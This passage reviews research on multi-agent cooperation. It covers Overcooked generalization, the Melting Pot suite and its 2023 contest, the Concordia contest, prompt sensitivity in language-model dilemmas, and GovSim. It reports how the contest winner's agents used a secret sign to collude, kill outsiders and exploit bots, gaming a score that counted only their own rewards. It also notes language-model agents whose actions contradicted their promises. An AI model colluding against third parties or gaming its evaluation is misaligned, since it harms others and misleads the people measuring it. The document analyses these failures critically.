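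3. For comparison, they trained agents for the same number of steps on a single classic kitchen. Some used plain self-play. Others used Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), in which an agent learns with a collection of partners at different stages of training, or E3T, which makes the partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict its actions.
4. They repeated each kind of training with six random seeds and paired agents from different runs.

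In the classic kitchens, the agents trained on many kitchens did better with unfamiliar partners than all three rivals, even though only the rivals had trained in those kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T agents scored zero. This second result is weaker evidence about how agents handle unfamiliar partners, because an agent that has learned to walk to a particular square will fail in a new kitchen with any partner.

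Good cross-play scores could also mean that every run happened to learn the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. To test this, Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods. In a simulated population that gradually adopts whichever method scores best in these pairs, their method tended to take over. A shared habit is therefore unlikely to fully explain the good scores.

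Eighty people played with the agents in two of the hardest classic kitchens. Agents trained on many kitchens scored higher with people than FCP agents did, but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. People still rated the agents trained on many kitchens the best to work with. These agents collided with people least often, and Jha and colleagues think they learned to keep out of the way because this is useful in almost any kitchen. Keeping out of the way may also have lowered their scores.

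Agents that received another 100 million steps of training in one classic kitchen did better with unfamiliar partners there but worse in new kitchens.

This experiment is the strongest constructive response to the worry that learned cooperation works only in the setting that produced it. The agents used an ordinary learning algorithm and trained in a wider variety of kitchens, but not with a variety of partners. They got better at working with strangers as well as at handling new layouts. The new kitchens still closely resembled the old ones. The recipe, the rules and the shared reward never changed, and even the five classic kitchens had the same wall plans as the kitchens used in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen in a different game, or in one where a partner might gain by not helping.

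### More levels or more partners

Evidence from other games is more mixed. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) varied the number of training maps, or levels, from one to 10,000 in four games: Overcooked, Capture the Flag, a traffic game and HarvestPatch, where players share patches of apples. Agents trained on more levels did better on 100 unseen levels in all four games. With about 1,000 training levels, the gap in performance between familiar and new levels almost disappeared.

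Training on more levels improved play on new levels but sometimes weakened it on familiar ones. In Capture the Flag, McKee and colleagues rated teams on the scale used for chess players. On new levels, the rating rose from 258 for teams trained on one level to 1,369 for teams trained on 10,000. On a level that all the teams had trained on, teams trained on 100 levels had the highest rating, 1,245, compared with 1,124 for those trained on 10,000.

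The researchers also varied the number of agents that trained together on a single level. They measured how often two agents from the same group would act differently in the same situation, and larger groups were more varied in all four games. This variety improved performance in Overcooked and Capture the Flag but made no difference in HarvestPatch or the traffic game. In the first two, going from one agent to two brought a large gain, and further increases brought smaller and smaller gains.

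In HarvestPatch, unlike in the team games, players have conflicting interests, so an agent's higher score with strangers doesn't necessarily benefit everyone. Melting Pot was built for this kind of game. The agents that earned most in HarvestPatch had trained on one level and played among others trained on 10,000. Agents in the opposite position earned least. Training on many levels may have made agents more restrained and so easier to exploit, but McKee and colleagues didn't test this.

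Much recent work still concentrates on partners. *PopGen* (2026) trains agents with a population of partners designed to behave in meaningfully different ways. These agents had the best worst-case score with unfamiliar partners in all four environments tested. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefits of varied environments without building a generator. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, they create virtual versions of a game by blocking some of its states, and report better coordination with unfamiliar partners, including people.

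McKee and colleagues varied levels and partners in separate experiments, and Jha and colleagues had little success combining the two. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* found private conventions among agents trained on many versions of a foraging game, and also in Overcooked. In the ring-shaped kitchen, some agents trained on many kitchens preferred to go clockwise and others counterclockwise. So training on varied kitchens reduces the problem of conventions but doesn't remove it.

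To make use of these differences, the researchers trained a new agent across many kitchens with six such agents as partners, each saved at an early, a middle and a late stage of training. The new agent also had to learn to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what its partner does. When 73 people played with it and with agents trained by five other methods, they scored highest with the new agent. The five included the method of Jha and colleagues but not E3T, which had produced higher scores with people than that method. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores, so the improvement did not come only from mixing kitchens and partners.

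There is also some direct evidence that the new agent adjusts to its partner. In one situation in the ring-shaped kitchen, the agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained. When the partner was a beginner, the agent more often put the onion in another pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

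## Melting Pot and its 2023 contest

Melting Pot, a suite of games from DeepMind, directly tests whether behavior learned with some partners carries over to strangers. In Overcooked, a stranger shares the agent's goal, but most Melting Pot games mix shared and conflicting interests, and strangers may free-ride, retaliate or attack. In 2023 the suite's developers helped run a public contest on cooperation that used these games, and the winning entry earned part of its score by treating strangers as enemies.

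### Familiar games, unfamiliar players

Melting Pot separates the players of a game from its substrate, the physical part made up of the map, the objects and the rules. Researchers may train agents on a substrate with any method and for as long as they like. For the test, they place some of these agents, the focal population, among a background population of players the agents have never met. A substrate combined with a particular background population is called a test scenario. Agents may not train in a test scenario, and they don't learn during the test.

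*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so they have to drive well in both cases. The suite therefore has two main kinds of scenario. In visitor mode, background agents outnumber focal agents, which often tests whether a newcomer can fit in with local habits. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, which usually tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. The 2021 version also had a universalization mode, which filled every player slot with copies of one agent to test what happens if everyone behaves alike.

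The protocol draws the focal agents at random from the trained population, which penalizes a fixed division of labor. Suppose seven agents train together in Clean Up, and two always clean the river while five always eat apples. They would score well in training. If a test then draws four focal agents with replacement, the chance of getting no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%. In that case, if the three background agents never clean either, apples soon stop growing.

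The main score is the average reward of the focal agents, leaving out the background agents. Because rewards differ greatly between games, the researchers convert it to a common scale:

score = (focal reward − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward).

An agent that moves at random usually gets the lowest reward, and an "exploiter", which has trained for its own reward in the test scenario, usually gets the highest.

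This scale can make agents look better than they are. In Coins, the suite's version of the Coin Game, an agent that moves at random earns a large negative reward. If it earned −100 and the best agent earned 10, an agent that earned nothing would score 100/110, or 0.91. Agapiou and colleagues warn that this makes their own scores in Coins misleadingly high, since none of their agents had learned to cooperate there. Exploiters can also set too low a standard, because an agent that trains only for its own reward may fail in a game that requires cooperation. In the Clean Up scenario where three free riders join the group, the exploiter did no better than an agent that moves at random.

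### Good training scores, poor tests

For the 2021 paper, the researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms on 21 substrates, for a billion steps each, and tested them in about 85 scenarios. They also trained prosocial versions, which shared their rewards. In the suite's Stag Hunt, two of the three prosocial versions did about as well in training as the selfish versions but scored closer to random movement in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

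This result is a good reason to test agents among strangers, because the weakness didn't show in the training scores. Prosocial training isn't always worse, though, since in Clean Up only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random movement.

In the universalization mode, copies of a single agent fill every place in the game. Agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE did badly in this mode in a game about running chemical reactions, although they did well in training and in other tests. Some of them had specialized and depended on others to do the rest of the work.

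By 2022, the suite had grown to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Selfish agents again did better on average than prosocial ones, but in the Stag Hunt, where two of the prosocial versions had failed a year earlier, prosocial agents now did best. The learning algorithm that had come last in 2021 came first. Agapiou and colleagues think this was mainly because they had added a component that rescales rewards during training. They had not tuned the algorithms carefully, and they ask readers not to treat the results as a definitive ranking. A higher score in Melting Pot can therefore come from better engineering as well as from better social skills.

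In several groups of games, including the cooking games and a version of rock-paper-scissors, the trained agents scored about the same as an agent moving at random. In one kind of cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent. It stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks, while the trained agents interfered with them.

### Strangers made to order

In all of these tests, the partners change while the physical game stays the same. Both papers state this limit, and Agapiou and colleagues describe the suite as measuring mainly social rather than physical generalization. An agent that does well in a Clean Up scenario has coped with new players on a map it had a billion steps to learn. The test doesn't show how the agent would behave if apples grew at a different rate or cleaning took twice as long.

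The new players are also part of the design. The researchers make each background agent, which they call a bot, in three steps:

1. They decide how the bot should behave and choose rewards that produce this behavior. They can reward a bot for cleaning, for example, although Clean Up itself gives no reward for it.
2. They train the bot. If no single reward produces the behavior they want, they train the bot to pursue several simple goals and write a short script that switches between them, such as one that makes it clean only while others are cleaning.
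3. They run the bot with other bots for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't do what they intended.

Melting Pot obtains some bots less directly. For a game about planting berries, its designers picked trained agents that happened to plant an unusual number of green ones. For a game about territory, they made bots aggressive by training them alongside others that received a bonus for shooting.

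Agapiou and colleagues' notes on each scenario show how much depends on these choices. The table covers five of the scenarios for Clean Up, which has seven players.

| Background bots | Focal agents | What the bots do | What works well for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 altruists | 3 | Spend much of their time cleaning, whatever the others do | Eating apples and never cleaning |
| 3 free riders | 4 | Never clean | Cleaning all at once, then returning to the apples together |
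| 4 turn-takers | 3 | Clean for 200 steps, then eat for 200 | Cleaning while the bots eat |
| 1 reciprocator | 6 | Cleans if at least two others are cleaning | Keeping at least two agents in the river |
| 5 suspicious reciprocators | 2 | Clean if at least three others are cleaning | Getting the bots started, then free-riding |

The bots in the last two rows reciprocate according to a threshold written into their script. A focal agent that gets them to clean has adapted to that threshold, and it might fail with a partner that remembers who cleaned last time. In the final row, two visitors can't reach the threshold of three by themselves, so at least one bot would have to start cleaning for some other reason.

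The table also shows that cooperating doesn't always earn the highest score. Free-riding on the altruists is harmless, since they clean anyway and rarely eat. Exploitation does more harm in one scenario of the suite's eight-player prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. A visitor among seven bots that always cooperate gets the highest reward by always defecting, which earns it 5 per encounter instead of 3 but lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the visitor can't know beforehand that these bots never retaliate. In other scenarios the bots retaliate for the rest of the episode after one or two defections, so trying to exploit strangers is risky. That is a reasonable defense of the set of scenarios as a whole, but a more exploitative agent still scores higher in the one where the bots always cooperate.

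Bots made this way have advantages over a random collection of trained agents. If an agent does well among bots that tolerate one defection and badly among bots that tolerate none, a researcher knows what caused the difference. The method also takes few resources and produces bots that can move and aim competently. However, focal agents meet only the kinds of strangers the designers thought of.

### The contest

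The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, ran the contest in late 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT. The foundation's announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023), defines cooperative intelligence as how well an agent can reach its own goals while making the group better off, across many different settings and partners. The organizers ranked the entries only by the focal agents' average reward. According to the announcement, they expected this to be enough because agents would have to cooperate to earn a high reward.

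Each team submitted agents for Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms, and the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, in which players collect items that stand for cooperation or defection and then confront each other in pairs.

Allelopathic Harvest has 16 players and 348 berry plants in three colors. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of plants of its color. With 116 plants of each color, the probability is 0.00058. If the players replant everything in one color, it rises to 0.00174, so berries ripen three times as fast. All players would therefore gain from agreeing on a color, but they have different preferences. Half of them get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other.

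In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and claim walls by painting them. Claimed walls give reward at random for as long as the player holds them. Two hits with a beam destroy a wall permanently or remove a player for the rest of the episode, and others can then claim the removed player's walls. Players can coexist peacefully by staying in their own rooms, but each can gain by invading a neighbor.

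Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report on the three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public ones | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out ones | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out ones | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The final ranking was not due to luck. The confidence intervals of the leading teams hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when Trivedi and colleagues discarded the best and worst quarters of the episodes, although this brought the scores closer together.

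The held-out scenarios were only partly new to the teams. During the ten-day practice phase, teams saw their scores on 12 of the final scenarios and could revise their agents in response. The organizers had also designed the held-out scenarios to resemble the public ones, with changes such as a different number of visitors or a different mix of bots. They later suspected that the two sets were too similar.

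### An entry with a secret sign

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote separate rules for each of the four games instead of training its agents. It refined the rules by watching how the agents performed.

In Territory: Rooms, the agents began by turning and firing their paint in a fixed sequence. If a neighbor did not perform the same sequence, they classed it as an outsider. Agents that met later in the episode greeted each other by firing paint once. The agents also classed a player as an outsider if it fired paint more than eight times, because a team member would have at most eight others to greet. At step 70, or earlier if an outsider came in, the agents began breaking through walls to take areas that were unclaimed or belonged to outsiders. When they could reach an outsider, they tried to shoot it while staying out of its range.

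The rules for Clean Up also began with a signal, in which the agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two agents nearest the water became cleaners, while the rest only ate apples. A cleaner left to eat if it saw no dirt for 20 steps or saw enough other players in the water to do the cleaning. In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents turned berries red and shot any green player that came within range.

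In the prisoner's dilemma, the winning entry's agents collected red items, which stand for defection, whenever they could see any, and green ones only otherwise. The entry therefore preferred to defect in the game closest to the textbook dilemma, apparently even against its own side. This hurt its results there, since Trivedi and colleagues estimate that it was the weakest in that game of the eight entries they profiled. It won the contest by doing very well in a few of the other games.

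Other teams had similar ideas:

- Team monkey_king also lined its agents up in Clean Up, and then assigned jobs according to how many teammates had arrived.
- Team rookie planned to have its agents in Allelopathic Harvest turn blue, an unpopular color, so that they could recognize each other. It had confused the codes for red and blue, noticed this only on the last day, and did badly in that game.
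- MeltingTeam, which used reinforcement learning, believed that the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own side and defect against everyone else. It found the two groups too hard to tell apart from images, so it trained its agents simply to cooperate.

The learning teams also added their own rewards. One team, Tess-v1, gave its agents a point for each player they killed in Territory: Rooms, and 30 points for each cooperative encounter in the prisoner's dilemma. Its agents' behavior, whether peaceful or violent, therefore came partly from these added rewards.

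### Cooperation against an outsider

Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal agents' rewards with those of the background agents. Teams with high focal scores often left the background agents with low rewards, and this was worst among the entries with hand-written rules. In one recording from Territory: Rooms, two focal agents kill the only background agent in their area and then divide the territory between themselves.

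The contest's scoring rule favors this. Suppose the three players could claim 30 walls between them, each worth one point. If they share equally, each gets 10. If the two focal agents remove the outsider without damaging any walls, they get 15 each and the outsider gets nothing. The focal average rises by half, while the total for all three is still 30. If the fighting destroys six walls, the total drops to 24, but the focal agents get 12 each, which is still more than they would get by sharing.

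The two focal agents cooperate with each other. They share a resource and do not attack each other, although each could probably gain by removing the other. Someone who watched only these two might call them trustworthy. But their cooperation harms a third party, much as sellers who agree to keep prices high harm their customers, except that here the victim is a player whose losses the organizers could measure.

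In a recording from Clean Up, the focal agents used background agents in a less obviously harmful way. The background agents cleaned the river if a focal agent started to. The focal agents lined up to find out who was on their side, got the background agents to begin cleaning, and then only ate apples. This leaves the cleaning to the background agents, but Trivedi and colleagues don't regard it as necessarily antisocial, since a clean river provides apples for everyone.

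A sign like the winner's is a convention, so it works only between agents that run the same rules. In most multi-agent tests, private conventions make agents worse at dealing with strangers. In this contest, the convention helped the agents because many scenarios included several members of the same team and the score counted only their rewards. Scenarios with one focal agent among strangers would have removed the benefit of recognizing teammates, though not the benefit of attacking everyone else. Deployed systems pose an equivalent danger if one company's agents work well together and for their own users at the expense of everyone else they deal with.

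The 2021 paper anticipated part of this problem. It proposed measuring the rewards of background agents as well, and found that these agents usually did better alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. Agapiou and colleagues kept the focal reward as the main measure partly because the total reward of all players is always zero in purely competitive games, and so is useless there. That reason hardly applies to the contest, whose organizers chose all four games because players could benefit from cooperating.

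### What the scores measured

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to work out which abilities explained the scores. The organizers had marked each of 16 demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention, as present or absent in each of the 51 held-out scenarios. Tešić and colleagues dropped duplicates and any demand that wasn't associated with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a scenario harder, which left seven demands.

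They then fitted a separate statistical model to each entry. The model gives an entry an ability θⱼ between 0 and 1 for each demand j, and a single base rate ρ for demands that are absent. For scenario i, let δᵢⱼ be 1 if demand j is present and 0 if it is absent. The entry's chance of coping with demand j is

λᵢⱼ = (1 − δᵢⱼ)ρ + δᵢⱼθⱼ,

which is just θⱼ if the demand is present and ρ if it isn't. The model's predicted score for the scenario is the product of all seven values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

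For example, an entry with a base rate of 0.95, a reciprocity of 0.6 and a forgiveness of 0.8 has a predicted score of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.37, in a scenario that demands only these two abilities. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its predicted score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. Because the model multiplies these values, a strong ability can't make up for a weak one. Small differences in the base rate also have a large effect. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces the second prediction from 0.70 to 0.48.

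The higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base rates, meaning they did best in scenarios that required none of the seven abilities. They were ahead of weaker entries in some abilities, but several lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and on following conventions. The entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness and coping with time pressure. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries probably gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability. This applied to some of the learning entries as well as the hand-written ones.

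The analysis has weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge:

- Some labels overlap completely. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism were present in exactly the same scenarios, as were teaching and sanctioning, so the scores can't reveal which of them mattered.
- Some demands appear in only a few scenarios, which makes the estimates of the corresponding abilities uncertain.
- For several entries, the labels predicted scores poorly. Two of the weaker submissions were no easier to predict from the labels than from their own average score. Tešić and colleagues drew up profiles only for entries where the model explained more than a quarter of the variation.
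- The model ignores which of the four games a scenario uses. An entry that is good at one game could therefore appear to have whatever abilities that game's scenarios happen to demand.

Calling these quantities prosocial abilities is also a problem because the model infers them from the focal agents' rewards. An entry that tricked a reciprocating bot into doing all the cleaning would get credit for reciprocity. A high base rate could come from exploiting strangers or, as Tešić and colleagues point out, from general competence, such as finding apples quickly. The low rewards of the background agents are more direct evidence that some leading entries did well at others' expense. The profiles also show that doing well in the contest was partly separate from doing well in scenarios that called for cooperation.

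### The organizers' response

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that they wrongly assumed agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and that they had not considered hand-written rules. They write that ranking teams game by game would have stopped entries from winning through a few strong results, and that using several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behavior. They also recommend more varied scenarios.

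These changes would make the contest a better test of how agents treat strangers, but they would not change the physical games or fix problems in them. For example, Willis and colleagues found that Externality Mushrooms, which was not in the contest, is not really a social dilemma.

The organizers defend the suite. Several learning entries beat the published baselines among co-players they had not met, which is some progress even if the ranking was flawed. The organizers suggest that hand-written rules did so well because the four games are easy for people to understand, and that trained agents might have the advantage in more complicated games. That is plausible, though the contest didn't test it. They also write that Melting Pot "remains an unsolved problem", with room for higher scores in most scenarios. Scores can improve, but the winning entry shows that a higher score need not bring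 more cooperation. A successor contest used language-model agents in Concordia, where they interact in writing.

### Newer results

It is hard to say how difficult Melting Pot still is, partly because some later papers use its games without its tests. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and evaluates agents in four of the games but deliberately leaves out the unfamiliar partners and gives all players a single shared reward. Both choices are reasonable for studying teamwork, but the shared reward removes the conflict of interest between players.

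Scores can also look closer to perfect than they are. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports a final score of 100% for its best method in three of the games, including Clean Up. Another method scores 0 in all three, so the scale apparently runs from the worst method in the comparison to the best. A score of 100% would then mean only that no other method did better, even if the agents in Clean Up could have kept the river cleaner.

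*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested a language-model agent in 30 of the suite's evaluation scenarios, spread over four games. The agent writes down guesses about another player's strategy, such as "always defects", and uses each guess to predict what that player will do next. A correct prediction counts as r = 1 and a wrong one as r = −1, and the value V of the guess changes by 0.3(r − V). The agent relies on a guess once its value reaches 0.7. A guess that starts at zero reaches this threshold after four correct predictions in a row, which raise its value to 0.3, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76.

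This agent outperformed the reinforcement-learning agents in three of the four games, although some of those agents had trained for a billion steps and it hadn't trained on the games. The result is promising for partner generalization because the agent works out during the game whom it is dealing with. However, its task was easier because it received the map as text and ordinary code planned its routes, while the usual agents had to learn everything from images. It also helped that many of the bots follow a rule that can be described in one sentence, since the agent works by guessing such descriptions. Cross and colleagues measured the agent's own reward, so their scores don't show how the background players fared.

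The newest evidence, from October 2026, is *OpenSocialJax*, which goes beyond Melting Pot's protocol by changing the physical rules as well as the players. It modifies Clean Up and Commons Harvest so that each episode has a new map and hidden rules. In its version of Clean Up, for example, agents must find out which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. Each of eight language models played in teams of five copies of itself, for five rounds under the same rules, with notes carried over between rounds.

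The models learned many of the hidden rules, but their cooperation still did not last. In Clean Up, nearly every team relied on fewer cleaners as the rounds went on. In Harvest, every team ate the last apple before the round ended. Claude Opus 5.5 made the apples last longest, but its copies did worse after the second round, when almost all of them concluded that the others would take any apples they left. Each model played each game under only three sets of rules, so the differences between models are uncertain.

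The experiment also tested a team of five different models. In Clean Up, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after noticing that another player never cleaned, and two of the other models almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any team of identical models except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had among its copies. In Harvest, Claude soon stopped sparing apples, and the mixed team used up the supply about as fast as the less restrained teams had. A ranking by each player's reward, like the one in the 2023 contest, would not count the apples that Claude's cleaning provided to the others in Claude's favor.

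## Language-model agents in written social dilemmas

The language models that played Clean Up and Commons Harvest in OpenSocialJax relied mostly on what they had learned from human writing, not on millions of steps of practice in those games. Most experiments on cooperation between language models work this way, which changes what we can infer from a cooperation rate.

### Payoffs that an agent only reads

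A payoff of 3 is a reward that changes a Q-learner's policy, but for a language model it is usually just a number in the prompt. If two language models cooperate, it doesn't follow that cooperation ever earned them more than defection. They may have worked out the best choice from the payoffs, or they may be imitating how people write about similar situations.

Language models may also recognize the game. Many textbooks explain that a selfish player should defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and they often add that tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story. On average, the models defected 91% of the time, as the textbooks say a selfish player should. The benchmark also has realistic stories with the same kinds of conflict. When the researchers added explicit payoffs to these stories, 14 models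 chose what was best for the group 10.6 percentage points less often on average. The payoffs may have made the incentives clearer, or they may have made the stories look like exercises in game theory.

The prompt is part of the environment, since it lies outside the agent and the researcher writes it. It often shows a language model the word "cooperate" as the name of an action, whereas gridworld agents never see the names their designers give to actions.

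### The Concordia contest

In late 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored a contest for language-model agents, a successor to the Melting Pot contest. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports the results. In Concordia, an agent reads what its character perceives and writes what the character tries to do. A game master, which is also a language model, determines what happens next. Another language-model component scores the outcome.

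The contest had five environments:

| Environment | What the characters do | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt | Depends on the game |
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub, though some close unexpectedly | Friends want to meet but prefer different pubs |
| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | A tough bargainer may lose the deal |
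| Labor Collective Action | Strike or keep working | A worker who doesn't strike keeps earning while others press for higher pay |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders | Leaders also have to satisfy their own villagers |

All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They wrote the code around it, such as a memory or a series of questions for the model to answer before acting. Using the same model made the comparison fair, but the results cover only one small model that is now old.

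For the final evaluation, the organizers used 14 held-out scenarios with unfamiliar characters. As in Melting Pot, a team's agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes visitors. The organizers also changed the time, the place and the number of players, which went further than the Melting Pot contest. But all the scenarios came from the same five environments, so the contest did not test agents on an unfamiliar kind of dilemma.

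The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible result in a scenario) to 1 (the highest). Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Several participants reported much higher scores during development than in the final evaluation, which suggests they had fitted their agents to the public scenarios.

The organizers ranked entries mainly by Elo, the chess rating system. The top entry had 1,588 points and the baseline 1,477. By the usual formula, an agent that leads by d points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons, which is about 65% for the top entry's lead of 111. The top entry was therefore only moderately better than the baseline.

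Even this lead disappeared when the top five entries and the baseline played among themselves in a final round. The leader dropped to last place by Elo, below the baseline, and to fourth by three other ranking methods. The entry that had been fourth ranked first by all four methods. Agents that do well among the organizers' characters don't necessarily do well among other strong agents.

Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. The organizers labeled the scenarios before the contest, so they could not have chosen the labels to fit the results. But with only five environments, it is hard to tell whether low scores reflect a skill or the game that requires it. The organizers list coordination only under Pub Coordination and convention following only under Reality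 Show, so a low score for convention following might just mean that Reality Show was difficult.

Participants also found that an agent's actions often didn't match what it had just said, which makes its promises hard to rely on. Two teams tried to detect copies of their own agent or likely colluders, much as the Melting Pot winner had done with its secret sign, but they finished 20th and 23rd of 26.

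The game master makes all of these results harder to interpret because it is a language model that determines, for example, whether a character's speech wins over a crowd. A high score could therefore come partly from writing in a way that this particular model rates as convincing.

### The same payoffs in different words

The contest did not test how much its results depended on wording. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They told each model to act as a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff, and presented this persona as plain prose, a descriptive bullet list or a table. Separately, they varied how they framed the game, for example in terms of morality or risk, and how they recorded earlier rounds. Each condition had 30 runs in which a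 model played a copy of itself.

The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the prose persona and in 23.0% with the bullet list. Both versions asked it to maximize its payoff, but it earned 1.48 fewer points per round with the bullet list. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, including both of the lower figures for Gemini. The comparison also assumes that the three personas mean the same thing. Whether they do is partly a matter of judgment, since a list can give more weight to a word like "strategic" than a paragraph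 does.

The format mattered more when both players could react. Changing from prose to the bullet list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies and by 75 points against a copy of itself. A likely reason is that one early defection can provoke another, whereas a scripted player that always cooperates never retaliates. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive to the format when it played a copy of itself. Testing how a single model responds to a prompt is therefore not enough to predict what a pair will do.

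The story around the payoffs can also affect cooperation. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more in a story about friends sharing than in one about business, averaged over three models and four games. This is weaker evidence because the estimate comes from a reconstruction of published results, reduced by 30% as a precaution, rather than from new experiments.

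### A shared lake and a house full of trash

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) applies the same idea to a shared resource. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If less than 5 tons remain, the fish stock collapses.

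The five agents can each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left in the lake double to 100. If each catches 12 tons a month instead, the lake holds 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, which is less than the 60 tons they had been catching together. They end up with 32 tons each, whereas catching 10 tons a month would have given them 120 each over a year.

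Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse* and tested 15 models in it. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. The stories about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river used the same arithmetic as the one about fishing in a lake, but models did worse in them. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier to reason about because it involves only fish, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass. They attribute most failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects, so an exhausted lake is not good evidence that the models were greedy.

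When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell to 33.3%. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* later largely reproduced the finding that larger models do better. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) did the same for the lake, and added a story with the same mathematical structure in which housemates have to remove trash before the house becomes unlivable. The table shows how many months out of 12 the resource or the house lasted on average. The "hint" is a line in the prompt about what happens if everyone takes too much.

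| Model | Lake | Lake with hint | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

Most models that ruined the lake kept the house livable, so a model's record at the lake was a poor guide to its behavior in an equivalent problem. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also found that agents discussed taking turns in the house, as people do with chores, but never at the lake. This looks like imitation of human habits. A simpler possibility is that the models tend to name large numbers, which would lead them to overfish the lake but remove plenty of trash from the house.

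The effect of the hint is similarly ambiguous. Piatti and colleagues based the hint on universalization, a moral test that asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the hint also states the largest catch that the lake can sustain. GPT-4o-mini may have lasted 12 months with the hint because it reasoned more morally, or because it no longer had to calculate that limit.

Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that mixed different models. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 both preserved the lake when they played with copies of themselves, but their results differed greatly when the group included one GPT-4o-mini agent. Four DeepSeek agents still lasted the full year, while four GPT-4-turbo agents lasted only 3.7 months on average. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek agents, the lake collapsed in the first month, before the discussion could have any effect.

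Translating the prompts into Japanese changed how long the lake lasted by at most a month, but it lowered the catch per agent from 119 to 86 tons for DeepSeek-V3 and raised it from 71 to 87 tons for GPT-4o.

Researchers in 2026 have changed other parts of GovSim's design:

- *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the discussion and the hint, so agents can coordinate only by observing past catches.
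- *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim gives all agents the same role and the same right to harvest. Its own version lets one agent take everything that is left.
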